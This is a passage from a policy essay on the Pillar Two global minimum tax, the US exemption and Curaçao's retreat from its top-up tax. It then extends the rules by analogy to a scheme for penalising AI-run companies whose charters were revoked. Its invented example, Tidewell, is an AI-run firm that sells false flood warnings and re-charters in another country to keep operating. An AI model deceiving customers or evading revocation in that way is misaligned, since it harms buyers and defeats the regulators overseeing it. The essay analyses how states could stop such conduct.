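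American groups still have to pay local top-up taxes, including those of EU member states, and the European Commission (2026) relies on this in defending the deal. But the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) had pointed out that an exemption could leave a gap where American groups earn profits in a country with no such tax.

American law fills only part of that gap. It taxes foreign profits at 12.6% to 14%, but the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, stresses that the law pools a company's profits from all foreign countries. An American group that earns €100 million in a haven at 0% and €100 million in another country at 30% pays €30 million on €200 million, an average of 15%, and may owe the United States nothing more. Pillar Two would charge €15 million on the haven profits alone.

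Curaçao, a small Caribbean country, responded to the exemption within months. It had sent parliament a draft law with a local top-up tax in December 2025, but its finance minister dropped that tax on 13 April 2026. According to EY's *Curacao's Pillar Two policy position* (2026), the government feared that the tax would make the island less attractive, particularly to subsidiaries of American groups. Before the exemption, the tax would have cost an American group nothing extra if another country would otherwise have collected the top-up, but now it could add to the group's costs.

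Curaçao's gain depends on the customer. An American group with no other foreign profits would owe tax at home on what it earned in Curaçao, and could probably set a local top-up tax against much of that bill. The group in the example, which already pays 30% elsewhere, would save almost the whole €15 million. Curaçao has dropped the part of the rules that would deter American groups, but it still plans to adopt the parent tax, which protects its own revenue. It is doing so partly to prevent other countries from using the backstop tax on groups based there.

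Sarson had listed retreats by low-tax countries as one of the ways the minimum tax could fail, but thought the danger had been reduced. Curaçao's reversal does not refute that, because it is one small country and had not yet introduced the tax. Bermuda and the Bahamas are forecasting more revenue, which they would have to replace if they reversed course as Curaçao did.

The United States could obtain an exemption that Curaçao could not because its retaliation would do more damage. Suppose country Q expects to collect €50 million a year by using the backstop tax on American groups, but American retaliation would cost its companies €200 million. Q should give up the tax. Retaliation by Curaçao would barely affect Q's companies. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* notes that the parent tax and the backstop tax still apply to groups whose ultimate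 parent is in a country without an exemption. A company therefore cannot escape them by moving its headquarters to a small haven, though it might by moving to the United States.

The members have promised to review the effects by 2029, including whether companies are moving their headquarters or shifting profits to places without a local top-up tax. They have also promised to act on any serious problem but have not said how, and another American threat could make it difficult for them to act.

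### A similar rule for revoked AI-run entities

The minimum tax could be a model for dealing with a registry that shelters an AI-run entity, although this is an inference from the tax rules, not an OECD proposal. Member states would agree in advance to impose a charge on any entity whose recognition another member had revoked for agreed reasons, or to bar their residents from dealing with it. They would not need every registry to join.

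Suppose country A revokes the charter of Tidewell, the invented forecasting company, for selling false flood warnings, and country C gives it a new charter for $10,000 a year. Tidewell sells $100,000 of forecasts a year to farms in participating countries and has $30,000 left after all its costs except the charter fee. The participating countries could put a 10% charge on those sales. If the farms can buy forecasts elsewhere, Tidewell has to absorb the charge, which leaves it with $20,000, enough to pay C and keep $10,000.

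A tax haven sells a lower tax bill, so a top-up tax of the same size removes the benefit. C sells Tidewell the ability to stay in business, which is worth up to the full $30,000. The participants would need to charge about 30% before Tidewell had nothing left to offer C, and they would have to know its costs to set the right rate. Forbidding the sales might be simpler. A ban also fits the purpose better, because Pillar Two lets a company stay in a haven once it has paid, whereas states that revoke recognition of a dangerous company want it to stop operating.

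A ban would resemble secondary sanctions, except that a group of states would agree on the grounds and penalties beforehand. Banks might have less reason to drop harmless AI-run companies out of caution, provided the states kept a clear public list of revoked entities and punished only those who ignored it.

The participants would also have to give C a reason to cooperate. Bermuda earns money by joining the minimum tax, but C would lose $10,000 a year by striking Tidewell off. The participants could let C keep any fines it collected from Tidewell's assets after victims and creditors had been paid. But that would be a single payment, and a company with many victims might have nothing left. The scheme would therefore depend more on making Tidewell unprofitable than on rewarding C.

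It would also be harder to enforce than the tax. Tax officials can start from a multinational's consolidated accounts, which cover all its subsidiaries. The OECD estimates that groups above the threshold control about 90% of corporate revenue, so officials can ignore small companies. A dangerous AI-run company might be small, keep no such accounts and reappear under another name. If Tidewell could find enough customers and computing power in C, the participants would have nothing to charge or forbid.

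A large host country would be the hardest case. If Tidewell were chartered in Delaware and the United States chose to defend it, other countries could probably still keep it out of their own markets, just as they can still apply local top-up taxes to American groups. Penalizing companies in third countries for dealing with Tidewell would be more like the backstop tax, which those other countries gave up for American groups when the United States threatened to retaliate.
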